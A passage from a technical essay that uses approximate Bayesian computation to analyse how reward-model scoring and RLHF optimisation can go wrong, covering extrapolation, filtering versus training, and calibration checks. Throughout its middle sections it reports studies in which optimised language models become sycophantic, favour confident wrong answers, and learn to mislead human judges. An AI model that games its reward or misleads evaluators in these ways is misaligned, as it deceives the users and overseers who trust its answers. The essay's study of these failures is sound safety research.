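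The pseudo-true value depends on the distance. In another of their examples, the model has one parameter θ and two summaries that both converge to θ. If the observed summaries converge to 1 and −1, the pseudo-true value under the usual distance is θ = 0. It moves to ½ if we weight squared errors in the first summary three times as heavily. If the model were correct, the weights would not matter, because the true value would match both summaries exactly.

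Tightening ε far below ε* can also shift the answer. Suppose the noise in each summary has a standard deviation of 0.1 at θ = 0 and 0.173 at θ = ½. The observed summaries are then 14.1 standard deviations from the typical output at θ = 0 and 9.1 from the typical output at θ = ½. A match is extremely unlikely at either value, but it is more than 10²⁴ times as likely at θ = ½. The accepted guesses therefore shift away from θ = 0, even though it fits better on average, towards values with noisier output.

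Other simulation-based methods respond to a mismatch in different ways. In *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025) fitted a time-series model whose variance is at least 1 to data with a variance near zero. ABC settled on the value they considered sensible. Another method, which measures the mismatch relative to the summary's noise, split its posterior among several other values. Of two neural-network methods, one did well and the other ended up at the edge of the permitted range. Kelly and colleagues write that such outcomes are hard to predict.

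### Extrapolating to a perfect match

ABC users often improve their output with *regression adjustment*. They fit a line that relates the accepted guesses to their simulated summaries, then slide each guess along the line to where its summary would have matched exactly:

θ_adjusted = θ − β · (S(z) − S(D))

Here β is the fitted slope. When the model is right, the correction is small and usually helps. When the model is wrong, the gap S(z) − S(D) never shrinks to zero, and the adjusted guesses settle at θ* − β · (b(θ*) − b₀), where θ* is the pseudo-true value. This adjusted value need not fit well, and it can even lie outside the range the model allows.

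Frazier, Robert and Rousseau tested this on the running example with 1,000 datasets at each of three true variances. Each analysis used 25,000 simulations and kept the nearest 1%. The table shows how often the nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean, with their average length in brackets.

| True variance | Accept-reject | Linear adjustment | Neural-network adjustment | Modified linear adjustment |
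|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (model correct) | 98% (0.47) | 94% (0.38) | 95% (0.39) | 94% (0.39) |
| 2 | 96% (0.61) | 72% (0.38) | 73% (0.44) | 80% (0.38) |
| 3 | 91% (0.62) | 46% (0.38) | 42% (0.50) | 71% (0.38) |

Part of the decline comes from assuming the wrong variance and would occur even without ABC. An interval computed with a variance of 1 is about 0.39 long, and it contains the true mean only 74% of the time when the variance is really 3. The further drop to 46% comes from extrapolation. Among 25,000 simulated datasets, the largest variance is typically about 1.7, yet the adjustment extends the fitted line to 3. A small error in the slope then becomes a large error in the answer, while the interval stays as narrow as before. Using a neural network to fit a curve instead of a line did not help.

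Accept-reject performed better because its intervals were wider. The extra width comes from a loose match, so it is hardly a reliable measure of uncertainty.

The modified adjustment in the last column shifts the guesses to the summary that the model typically produces at the accept-reject estimate, instead of to the observed summary. The model can produce this target, and the adjustment's coverage of 71% is close to the 74% expected from the wrong variance alone.

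Frazier, Drovandi and Loaiza-Maya (2020), in *Robust Approximate Bayesian Computation*, found the same drift when a third of the observations came from a wider bell curve. They ran a million simulations and kept the nearest 500. As the spread of the outliers grew, plain ABC stayed centred on the right value, but the adjusted version moved steadily away from it. Their remedy adds an adjustable correction to each simulated summary, with a prior that favours corrections near zero. The corrections absorb the mismatch, so both versions stay centred, and large corrections indicate which summaries the model can't reproduce.

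Dropping a troublesome summary can also work. In the running example, using only the sample mean removes most of the problem. More generally, Kelly and colleagues point out that an insufficient summary can make inference more robust if the information it discards is about features that don't matter.

### Scores that good responses rarely reach

The implications for reward models are an inference from these results. A language model gives nearly every text some probability, so a high score is seldom impossible. The practical limit is the score that good responses reach in a feasible number of draws. The related coverage coefficient from the regret bounds measures how rare a better policy's responses are under the reference model.

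A pass-or-fail verifier makes an unreachable target obvious, because a model that can't solve the problem produces no accepted responses. Best-of-n and top-1% selection always return something, even when none of the responses reach the target, as ABC does when it keeps the nearest 1% of simulations.

The responses they return may resemble the flukes in the two-summary example. Suppose 99% of the reference model's responses are of a familiar kind, and their scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 1% are unusual. Their average score is no higher, but their scores have a standard deviation of 2 because the reward model saw few texts like them in training.

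| Threshold | Share of all responses accepted | Share of accepted responses that are unusual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 7% |
| 3 | 0.20% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.026% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 99.5% |

The errors here have thin tails, and no response uses a trick to raise its score. The unusual responses dominate the accepted set only because their scores are noisier, so a high threshold favours text that the reward model scores least accurately.

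Training the model further is somewhat like regression adjustment. Each update makes high-scoring responses more likely, and the next batch is sampled from the updated model. After many updates, the model may write text that the reference model would not have produced in billions of draws. The reward model was not trained on comparisons of such responses, so its scores for them are extrapolations.

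Unlike regression adjustment, which never reruns the simulator at the adjusted value, reinforcement learning scores every new response afresh, so the extrapolation happens inside the reward model. Kelly and colleagues describe a similar weakness in neural methods for simulation-based inference, where a low validation loss shows only that the network works on data from the assumed simulator. Likewise, if all the responses came from the reference model, a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons shows only that it works on responses from that model.

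### Is filtering safer than training?

If this analogy is right, filtering the reference model's output should fail less badly than training against the same score. AI safety researchers have debated this claim. The argument for it is that in ordinary text, features raters reward, such as sounding well reasoned, tend to accompany features they want, such as being right. Filtering relies on this correlation, which training can break.

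In a toy model, truthfulness is (a + b)/3 and persuasiveness is (a + c)/3, where a, b and c vary independently with standard deviation 1 and have averages of 1, 1 and 1.2. Filtering for the most persuasive of four responses raises average persuasiveness from 0.73 to 1.22 and average truthfulness from 0.67 to 0.91. If training can instead change the weights on a, b and c from one third each, keeping their sum at one, it maximises persuasiveness by putting all the weight on c. Average persuasiveness is then 1.2, about the same as with filtering, but truthfulness is zero.

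The main objection is that if KL-penalised training reached its optimum, π_β, it would only reweight the reference model's outputs, as filtering does. The toy model's result arises because training can adjust only three weights, and no setting of them gives π_β.

Filtering may also look safer because people rarely filter as strictly as they train. If c had an average of 5, training would reach a persuasiveness of 5, but a filter would need about ten billion draws to find one such response.

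Another example from the debate compares a threshold with an exponential rule, although it seems to favour filtering. Imagine a million ordinary sentences with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, plus one bad sentence that scores 100,000. Keeping only sentences that score above 99 returns the bad one about once in 10,000 draws. Under π_β, the bad sentence dominates unless β is above roughly 7,200, and the best ordinary sentence is then only 1.4% more likely than the worst. Exact rejection sampling with the same β has the same target, so it has the same problem. Capping scores at 100 would solve it for either method.

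Best-of-n and reinforcement learning are also closer in theory than the analogy suggests. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, in a simplified setting, that best-of-n approaches the solution of KL-constrained reinforcement learning as responses get longer, provided that n grows exponentially with their length. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the connection to models with memory. But at 0.1 nats of KL per token, the required n is about 150 for a response of 50 tokens and nearly 500 million for one of 200. Sampling that many responses is impractical, so best-of-n can't move as far from the reference model as training can.

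### What the experiments found

The scaling experiments by Gao and colleagues offer a direct test, since they used the same proxies for both methods. At first, reinforcement learning did worse than best-of-n for the same proxy score, as the analogy predicts. But its gold reward then peaked at a *higher* level. With d again the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted

R(d) = d(α − β · log d)

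where α and β are fitted constants. Under this formula the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak, compared with four times for best-of-n. By that measure, training declined more gently past its peak.

Filtering tends to look better when methods are compared by KL. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites earlier work in which best-of-n often had a higher win rate than KL-regularised reinforcement learning at a given KL. However, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare methods, because a change in style can increase KL without affecting either reward.

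They also found that an explicit KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It raised the proxy score achievable at a given KL but not the gold reward, though they caution that this could depend on the training settings.

If the damage comes from scores that nobody has checked, new labels should reduce it. Gao and colleagues predict from their formula that training in k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, raises the final gold reward by β · d · log k. This assumes the constants stay the same and the distances d add up across rounds. They did not test the prediction.

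Filtering is also vulnerable. Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of the earlier example in which heavy-tailed errors eliminate the gain from a strict threshold.

They also searched for odd texts directly, by optimising token strings for a high score from a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The best string scored only about 1.9 points above a typical response, and the language model would have written it with probability e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that used it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the reference model and gain about 0.02 points. For that reward model, at least, their search found no way to get a very high score while staying close to the reference model, though a better search might.

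Training can go wrong even when the score is perfect. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Ideally, the trained model would produce the reference model's correct proofs in their original proportions, as filtering out the incorrect ones does. The team compared several training methods on 200 unseen problems, with 256 attempts at each.

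A model trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, was much more likely than the original model to succeed on the first attempt, but the original model did better when each had 16 attempts. Training made many problems of medium difficulty easy, but the trained model failed in 256 attempts on some problems that the original model could occasionally solve. On one problem, 16 samples from the trained model were all identical.

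Kruszewski and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which heavily penalises wrong proofs but barely penalises leaving out correct ones. Training on filtered samples minimises KL(π* ‖ π), which does penalise those omissions. They also trained with a family of divergences between the two. A setting near the second gave the best results with 256 attempts, and only three problems became unsolvable.

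On one problem that was examined closely, the proofs from every trained model were already likely under the original model, so training had narrowed the output rather than extrapolated beyond it. The experiment covers one model and one task. Narrowing could be worse with a learned reward model, since training might concentrate on responses that the model scores too highly.

Together, these results support only a weaker version of the inference. Training can move further than filtering from the responses that people have checked, but it does not consistently do worse at distances both methods can reach.

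### Two warning signs from ABC

Frazier, Robert and Rousseau propose two ways to detect a mismatch. In the first, the user plots the acceptance rate against the tolerance ε. If the model is correct and ε is larger than the noise in the summary, the rate is roughly proportional to εᵏ, where k is the number of parameters. With one parameter the plot is a straight line.

In the running example, ignoring noise, a guess θ passes if (θ − 1)² + ε*² ≤ ε², so the acceptance rate is proportional to √(ε² − ε*²). Plotted against ε, the rate bends and reaches zero at ε = ε* instead of at ε = 0. With 100 tolerances, ranging from one that accepts the nearest 0.1% of simulations to one that accepts the nearest 10%, the bend became clear once the true variance exceeded about 1.33. Users who are unsure what shape to expect can draw the same plot for datasets simulated from the model and compare.

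The power law does not carry over to reward scores, because it describes how fast a neighbourhood around a fixed point shrinks, whereas a reward threshold cuts off a tail. How fast the acceptance rate falls as the threshold rises depends on the distribution of scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, 2.3% lie more than 2 standard deviations above the mean, 0.13% more than 3, and 0.003% more than 4. This steep fall does not show whether the score is sound.

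The comparison with a reference curve still works here. A developer could collect responses to the same prompts that people have judged good, and plot how many pass each threshold. If hardly any pass a given threshold, it selects for something other than the quality of the response.

In ABC the sign of trouble is too few acceptances, but here it can also be too many. In the example with 1% unusual responses, suppose the good responses have the same scores as the familiar ones. The reference model's responses then score above a threshold of 4 about eight times as often as good responses do. Detecting this difference takes a lot of data. Out of 100,000 responses of each kind, about 26 from the reference model and 3 good ones would score above 4. With 10,000 of each and a threshold of 3, the counts would be about 20 and 14, too close to tell apart. Comparing acceptance rates also misses bad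 responses that score no higher than good ones.

The second method compares the plain and adjusted versions of ABC. If the model is correct and the tolerance is small enough, the two should nearly agree. To set the threshold for a suspicious difference, the user simulates datasets from the model, runs both versions on each, and takes the 95th percentile of the differences. In the running example, comparing posterior means this way detected the mismatch 96% of the time when the true variance was 2, and 99% of the time when it was 3.

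A developer could also compare a filtered model with a trained one, but this is a weaker test, because two methods that both reach π_β will agree even if the score is bad. A disagreement shows that training has not reached π_β, for example because it narrowed the output, as GRPO did in Lean. To decide how large a difference counts as a disagreement, the developer could measure the usual difference on tasks with an exact verifier, where the score is known to be right.

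## Can a score tell apart kinds of behaviour that earn the same marks?

A response can earn a high score because it is correct or because it is persuasive. A developer who keeps high-scoring responses needs to know whether the score separates the two. ABC users have a similar problem when they compare two models of how their data arose. A summary can be sufficient for estimating each model's parameter and still be useless for choosing between them.

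### The factor that ABC leaves out

Bayesian statisticians compare two models, M₁ and M₂, with the *Bayes factor*:

B₁₂(D) = p(D|M₁) / p(D|M₂)

Here p(D|M) is the probability of the data D under model M, averaged over the prior for that model's parameter. If the models were equally likely beforehand, a Bayes factor of 10 makes M₁ ten times as likely as M₂.

ABC estimates the Bayes factor by counting the accepted simulations from each model. It picks a model at random, draws a parameter, simulates a dataset, and keeps the dataset if its summary is within a set tolerance of the observed summary. If 300 of the accepted datasets came from M₁ and 100 from M₂, the estimate is 3. With unlimited simulations and a tolerance of zero, this ratio equals B₁₂(S), the Bayes factor based on the summary S(D) alone.

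To see how this differs from the full Bayes factor, note that S is calculated from D, so

p(D|M) = p(D|S(D), M) · p(S(D)|M)

If S is sufficient within a model, the first factor on the right doesn't depend on the model's parameter. Write g₁(D) and g₂(D) for this factor under the two models. Dividing one equation by the other gives the identity that Robert and colleagues put at the centre of their warning about ABC:

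B₁₂(D) = [g₁(D) / g₂(D)] · B₁₂(S)

ABC estimates only the last factor. The ratio g₁/g₂ compares how the two models spread probability over the datasets with the same summary. It equals one in a few known cases, but otherwise it can be arbitrarily large or small. More computation doesn't correct for this, because the ratio isn't part of what ABC estimates.

### Two datasets with the same sum

Suppose the data are 100 counts, such as the number of calls a switchboard receives in each of 100 minutes. Under M₁ they follow a Poisson distribution, in which counts stay fairly close to the average. Under M₂ they follow a geometric distribution, which produces more zeros and more large values. The prior for the Poisson mean is exponential with mean 1, and the prior for the geometric distribution's parameter is uniform between 0 and 1.

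The sum of the counts is sufficient within each model, so anyone who knows which model is right needs only the sum to estimate its parameter. But the models disagree about how a given sum is divided among the minutes. The Poisson model scatters the calls at random, like balls thrown into boxes, while the geometric model makes every possible division equally likely. For n counts y₁, …, yₙ with sum S, this gives

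g₁/g₂ = [(n+S−1)! / (n−1)!] / [nˢ · y₁! · y₂! ⋯ yₙ!]

The table applies the formula to two invented datasets, each with 100 counts that add up to 100.

| Minutes with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 calls | Bayes factor from the sum | Bayes factor from all the data |
|---|---|---|
| 37, 36, 19, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1.47 | 4,400 to 1 for Poisson |
| 50, 25, 12, 7, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1.47 | 111,000 to 1 for geometric |

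The full data leave little doubt in either case, but the sum gives the same feeble answer for both.

Collecting more data doesn't fix this. If the counts have a long-run average of θ₀, the Bayes factor from the sum converges to

(θ₀ + 1)² · e^(−θ₀)

With enough data, the sum determines the average, θ₀, and the comparison then depends only on the density each prior gives that value. The density is e^(−θ₀) under the exponential prior and 1/(1+θ₀)² under the geometric model's prior, and the limit is the ratio of the first to the second.

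The limit peaks at 1.47, when θ₀ = 1, so the sum can't provide strong evidence for the Poisson model, however much Poisson data there is. At θ₀ = 10, the sum favours the geometric model by about 180 to 1, whichever model is true.

(The published formula also divides by θ₀. An earlier version of the work, Robert, Marin and Pillai (2011), in *Why approximate Bayesian computational (ABC) methods cannot handle model choice problems*, contains the step-by-step proof, and one line of it drops a factor of S/(n+1), which tends to θ₀. The two formulas agree at θ₀ = 1, and the conclusion is the same either way.)

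The earlier version also cites an experiment on time series, in which the models differed in how many past shocks affect each value. For one simulated series, the ABC estimate of the Bayes factor settled at about 2.3 as the tolerance shrank, while the true value was 17.7. For another, the estimate was 0.25 and the true value was 0.004. Both estimates favoured the right model but greatly understated the evidence.

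*Insufficient Gibbs Sampling* (Luciano, Robert and Ryder, 2023) removes ABC's tolerance for some common summaries, such as the median and quartiles. Its method calculates the summary's Bayes factor without ABC's approximation, but whether that Bayes factor favours the right model still depends on the summary.

### How often the choice goes wrong

Robert and colleagues also measured the problem in population genetics. They simulated 100 datasets, each with 15 individuals from each of three populations and only five genetic markers, so that the right answer would often be unclear. For each dataset they calculated the probability of two possible histories, first with ABC and then with a slower method that uses the full data. ABC kept the 500 closest of 2 million simulations.

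| Question about the third population | Summary statistics | Datasets where ABC reached the opposite conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the other two did it split from? | 24 | hardly any |
| Which of the other two did it split from? | 15 | 12% |
| Is it a mixture of the other two, or a branch of one? | 24 | 26% |

When Robert and colleagues repeated the mixture question with 50 markers and 100 individuals per population, ABC chose the true history for all or nearly all of the datasets. So the counts example is a worst case, and insufficient summaries can work well when the data are rich. But a user can't tell from the identity in advance whether a given set of summaries will work, so they recommend simulating datasets from each model and counting how often ABC picks the wrong one.

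### When a summary can choose

Adding a second number repairs the counts example. *Likelihood-free estimation of model evidence* (Didelot, Everitt and colleagues, 2011) shows that the sum of the counts and Σ log yᵢ! are together sufficient for choosing between the two models. In the table above, Σ log yᵢ! is 30.3 for the first dataset and 50.3 for the second.

Their general method is to build a larger model that contains both candidates as special cases. Any summary that is sufficient for the larger model is also sufficient for choosing between the candidates, because choosing between them then means estimating a parameter. They tested the pair of statistics on 1,000 datasets of 100 counts, and the ABC estimates were close to the exact Bayes factors.

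Robert and colleagues accept the mathematics but doubt that it helps in practice, since short sufficient summaries are rare. Even in their own application, Didelot and colleagues compared four histories of human population growth using three summaries that they acknowledge are not sufficient for choosing between them. Their Bayes factor of 33 against a temporary collapse in population therefore leaves out a factor that nobody has calculated.

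*Relevant statistics for Bayesian model choice* (Marin, Pillai and colleagues, 2011) gives a less demanding condition. As data accumulate, a typical summary settles at some value. The paper proves, under technical conditions, that the Bayes factor eventually picks the true model if no parameter value in the wrong model makes the summary settle at the same value. If both models can reproduce that value, the Bayes factor favours the one with fewer effective parameters, whether or not it is true. If they have equally many, the Bayes factor never becomes decisive. The sum fails in the counts example because both models can produce any average.

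Their main illustration compares a normal distribution with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Both have variance 1 and an unknown centre. With the sample's mean, median and variance as summaries, ABC gave the normal model a probability of around 0.5 to 0.6 for large samples from either distribution. These summaries couldn't separate the models because they have the same possible long-run values under both. With only the median distance from the median, ABC gave the normal model a probability near one for normal data and near zero for Laplace data, because that distance settles at 0.67 for normal data and 0.49 for Laplace data, wherever the centre is.

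They also applied the condition to the genetic question of which population a third one split from. A single genetic distance between two populations isn't enough to answer it, because a higher mutation rate under one history produces the same distance as a lower rate under the other. Any two of the three distances are enough, since no mutation rate can make both match across the two histories.

ABC users can check the condition by simulation. They fit each model, simulate new data from both fits, and test whether the average summaries differ. In 100 trials on the normal and Laplace example, the test detected no difference about 95% of the time when the summaries were the mean, median and variance, but always detected one when they also included the median distance.

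### Correct answers and persuasive ones

The step from these theorems to reward models is an inference. The response takes the place of the dataset, and the two kinds of response, "correct" and "persuasive but wrong", take the place of the models. Within each kind, quality varies as a parameter would: a correct answer can be clear or muddled, and a wrong one can be polished or clumsy. For a response y with score r, the same algebra gives

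p(y|correct) / p(y|persuasive) = [p(y|r, correct) / p(y|r, persuasive)] · [p(r|correct) / p(r|persuasive)]

Selection by score can change the proportions of the two kinds only through the last factor. If both kinds earn the same distribution of scores, that factor equals one at every score, so the proportions stay the same.

Suppose 80% of a reference model's responses to some prompt are correct and 20% are persuasive but wrong. The reward model ranks responses perfectly within each kind, but both kinds have the same distribution of scores. Two responses drawn at random are of the same kind 68% of the time, and the reward model always orders these pairs correctly. It orders the other 32% correctly half the time, so its overall accuracy is 84%, which would look respectable on a benchmark. Yet the response selected by best-of-1,000 sampling is still wrong 20% of the time.

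Collecting more comparisons from the same annotators doesn't help either, if they too can't tell the kinds apart.

In practice the two distributions of scores will rarely be identical. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when they differ. (*Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong.) If a share p of the reference model's responses show some unwanted behaviour, exact sampling from π_β changes that share by

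p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among responses with the behaviour, m₀ is the average among the rest, and Z is the average over all responses. The behaviour becomes more common if m₁ is larger than m₀ and less common if it is smaller. They prove a similar result for best-of-n. The factor p(1 − p) means that selection has little effect on a behaviour that the reference model almost never or almost always shows.

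The table applies the formula to the example with 20% persuasive answers. Scores within each kind of answer follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 unless the table gives a different value.

| Strictness | Same scores for both kinds | Correct answers score 0.3 higher | Persuasive answers score 0.3 higher | Correct answers score 0.3 higher, but persuasive ones have a standard deviation of 1.2 |
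|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| β = 1 | 20% | 16% | 25% | 19% |
| β = 0.5 | 20% | 12% | 31% | 25% |
| β = 0.25 | 20% | 7% | 45% | 72% |

The score does help in the second column of percentages, so the ABC result doesn't rule out separating two kinds of behaviour with a single number. For example, a reliable pass-or-fail verifier completely separates correct answers from persuasive wrong ones.

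The last column shows where Marin and Pillai's condition falls short for reward models. In ABC it is enough for the summary's long-run averages to differ, but a single response gives no long run of scores to average over, so the spread of the scores matters too. Strict selection favours the persuasive answers here because their scores are noisier, despite their lower average, as it did the unusual responses in the earlier example. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about sycophancy, where a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can reverse the effect of a lower average.

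### What reward models prefer

Recent tests have examined whether real reward models favour persuasive responses. They cover three features that can make a wrong answer attractive: agreement with the user, length and confidence.

Shapira and colleagues compared the rewards for responses that agree with the user and responses that correct the user, across a range of models and datasets. The agreeing responses had the higher average score for a nontrivial fraction of prompts. In every configuration they tried, such gaps led to a change in behaviour after optimisation.

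*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found a weaker effect. It compared responses with versions made more sycophantic. Language models acting as judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, whereas people chose it about half the time, and four reward models had preference rates much like people's. A rate near one half means that sycophantic and plain responses earn about the same marks, so selection would leave sycophancy at the reference model's level rather than reduce it.

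In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of current rankings, and found that problems with sycophancy, length and overconfidence persist despite earlier efforts to fix them.

The test for length used school mathematics problems with three answers each: a wrong one averaging 184 words, a correct one averaging 171, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477. An older reward model could hardly distinguish correct answers from wrong ones at ordinary length but usually preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one, so it was rewarding length. Developers had trained several newer models on data curated to remove this preference, and these models sometimes made the opposite error, preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

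The newer models therefore still mix up length and correctness, but in the opposite direction. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues more generally that correcting one bias can redirect optimisation towards another.

The evidence on confidence is the most relevant to persuasion. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. Adding this hedge to the correct answer reduced the five reward models' accuracy in preferring it to a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. A response can therefore gain marks by sounding sure, whether or not it is right.

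Annotators seem to be part of the cause. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research in which people noticed fewer factual errors in text with a more assertive tone. If annotators miss an error because of the tone, the reward model learns from their comparisons to score the confident wrong answer like a correct one. Training can make the problem worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported that people judging a model's answers approved wrong ones more often after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

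Some of the missing information may still exist inside the reward model. Fein and colleagues found the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to hedging and removed it before the final score was computed. Afterwards, all five models tended to prefer the direct version of an answer on questions where they could identify the correct answer, and the hedged version where they couldn't. A general preference for confidence had hidden this difference in the original scores.

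The same technique reduced the length bias but did not work well for sycophancy, which seems to involve more than one direction. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) instead proposes giving sycophancy its own entry in a rubric, so that developers can see how much it adds to the reward and penalise it. This resembles Didelot and colleagues' remedy of adding a statistic on which the two models differ, but it requires developers to know which difference to look for.

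## Which calibration checks carry over, and what do they miss?

Weather forecasters are *calibrated* if it rains on 30% of the days when they announce a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage. ABC users check their posteriors in a similar way, and developers can check a reward model too, once they have turned its scores into probabilities. These checks are good at detecting overconfidence but much worse at detecting lost information, which is the bigger worry when responses are accepted or rejected based on a single score.

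### Testing inference on known answers

As mentioned earlier, ABC users can simulate any number of problems with known answers. This is the idea behind *simulation-based calibration checking*. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, describe the steps:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior. This is the true value.
2. Simulate a dataset with it.
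3. Run the inference on that dataset to get M draws from the approximate posterior.
4. Count how many of the M draws lie below the true value, breaking ties at random. This count is the true value's *rank*.
5. Repeat many times, and test whether the ranks are spread evenly from 0 to M.

If the posterior is correct, the true value and the M draws come from the same distribution for each dataset, so the true value's rank among the draws is equally likely to be any number from 0 to M. If the posterior is too narrow, the true value falls outside the draws too often, and ranks pile up at 0 and M. If it is too wide, they pile up in the middle. Overly narrow posteriors are common enough to worry about. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) shows that neural-network methods for the same task can produce them.

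Testing *coverage* is nearly the same thing. It checks whether a 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time, and likewise for every other level. Prangle, Blum and colleagues (2013) use this test to choose the tolerance ε in *Diagnostic tools for approximate Bayesian computation using the coverage property*.

In the earlier example, where the summary averages only 25 of 100 measurements, such a test would detect a loose tolerance but not the information lost by the summary. The ABC posterior has variance 0.04 + ε². At ε = 0.2, its nominal 95% intervals contain the true mean 99.4% of the time, so the test would reveal the miscalibration. At ε = 0, they contain it exactly 95% of the time, so the intervals pass the test even though they are twice as wide as they would be with all the data.

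### The reliability diagram

When the unknown is which of several models produced the data, Prangle and colleagues check the probabilities ABC gives the models, because there are no intervals to check. Among simulated datasets for which ABC gives model 1 a probability of w, model 1 should be the true source in a fraction w of cases. To test this, they divide the probabilities into bins and plot how often model 1 was the source in each bin.

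Prangle and colleagues tried the test on a published study that compared three histories of the human population. The study had run 100,000 simulations of each history and kept the closest 0.5%. The probabilities of the three histories failed the test without regression adjustment, but passed with it at every tolerance Prangle and colleagues tried. They also warn against relying on one summary number. In another example, comparing model 1's overall frequency with its average probability missed failures that were plain in the plot.

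Machine-learning researchers call this plot a *reliability diagram*, and it carries over to reward models if we replace "model 1 produced the data" with "the response is good". *SWE-RM* (2025), which introduces a reward model for programming agents, defines calibration as the requirement that a fraction α of the outputs with a score of α should be good. The usual one-number summary is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, with each bin weighted by its share of the responses.

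A reward model trained on comparisons predicts preferences, and one can draw a diagram for these predictions too. It shows, for example, whether annotators prefer the first response 73% of the time when the model predicts that they will. This test is weaker because preferences don't show whether a response is good in absolute terms.

The calibration check tests nothing when two responses have the same score. In the four-type example, A (right and well explained) and B (confident but wrong) are tied, so the predicted preference is 50%. Under the simple annotator model described earlier, annotators would prefer A 97% of the time. But if A comes first in half of the pairs, the first response wins half the time, so the 50% prediction is perfectly calibrated.

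### How an uninformative answer passes

Prangle and colleagues prove that the prior has correct coverage. If the inference ignores the data and always returns the prior, the true value and the M draws come from the same distribution, so the ranks are still uniform. This is a problem for ABC, because an infinite tolerance returns exactly the prior. In one of their experiments, where the data came from either a normal or a skewed distribution, very tight and very loose tolerances passed the test, while those in between failed.

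The corresponding reward model gives every response the same number. In the four-type example, 49% of all responses are good, so a model that always outputs 0.49 has a calibration error of zero. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) points out this weakness of binned calibration measures.

Modrák and colleagues prove more generally that if an inference method ignores part of the data but handles the rest correctly, it passes every test whose *test quantity* (the number that the test ranks) doesn't depend on the ignored part. That part could be one measurement, the decimals lost in rounding, or everything that a summary S leaves out. The last case is ABC with a tolerance of zero. Its output, the partial posterior, passes however little S retains, as long as the test quantity depends only on the parameter and S.

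We can infer that a perfectly calibrated reward score can still be insufficient. In the four-type example, we can replace the scores 2, 1 and 0 with the share of responses at each score that are good, which is 0.725, 0.8 and 0.1. The new scores are perfectly calibrated, so 72.5% of the responses scored 0.725 are good. But these responses are still a mixture of As, which are good 90% of the time, and Bs, which are good 20% of the time.

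### Measuring what calibration leaves out

A *proper scoring rule* grades predicted probabilities in such a way that the best expected grade goes to the true probability. The Brier score is one example. It is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting good as 1 and bad as 0, so lower is better. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, build on a theorem that splits the expected score under any strictly proper rule into three parts. For the Brier score and a prediction s, the split is

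E[(s − outcome)²] = E[(s − g)²] + E[(g − q)²] + E[q(1 − q)]

where q is the goodness probability and g is its mean among responses with the same prediction. The first term is the *calibration loss*. The second is the *grouping loss*, introduced earlier as the variation of q within a level set. The third is the *irreducible loss*, which remains even if every prediction equals q.

The table compares four ways of assigning probabilities in the four-type example.

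| Predictor | Predictions for A, B, C and D | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.49 for all | 0 | 0.139 | 0.111 | 0.250 |
| Calibrated three-level score | 0.725, 0.725, 0.8, 0.1 | 0 | 0.037 | 0.111 | 0.148 |
| Overconfident four-level score | 0.99, 0.5, 0.95, 0.3 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.143 |
| True probabilities | 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

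(Perez-Lebel and colleagues add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which would double every loss in the table.)

The three-level and four-level scores have almost the same Brier score, but only the three-level score passes a calibration test. A developer should still prefer the four-level score, because recalibration would turn it into the true probabilities but leave the three-level score unchanged. *Recalibration* replaces each prediction with the observed frequency of good responses among responses given that prediction.

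The grouping loss is also directly linked to the earlier limit on selection. Under log loss, the three-level score has a grouping loss of 0.088 nats, of which good responses contribute 0.033. Dividing that 0.033 by the overall good rate of 0.49 gives 0.067 nats, the part of the distance from π* that no acceptance rule could remove.

*SWE-RM* argues that a calibrated reward model adds no systematic bias to reinforcement-learning updates. Avoiding that bias seems to require more than calibration, because equal rewards of 0.725 for A and B don't push the model towards A, while rewards based on true verdicts would.

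### Estimating the grouping loss

The grouping loss depends on q for individual responses, which is unknown, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the loss. They take examples with similar scores, split them into regions by some other feature, and compare the observed frequencies across regions. If the score contained all the relevant information, these frequencies would differ only by noise.

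The method finds the regions with a decision tree that uses the features in the network's last hidden layer. It fits the tree on one part of the data and measures the frequencies on another, so that chance patterns in the first part aren't counted as real differences. It then subtracts two sources of false alarms: random differences between small regions, and real differences in q that arise only because a bin pools slightly different scores.

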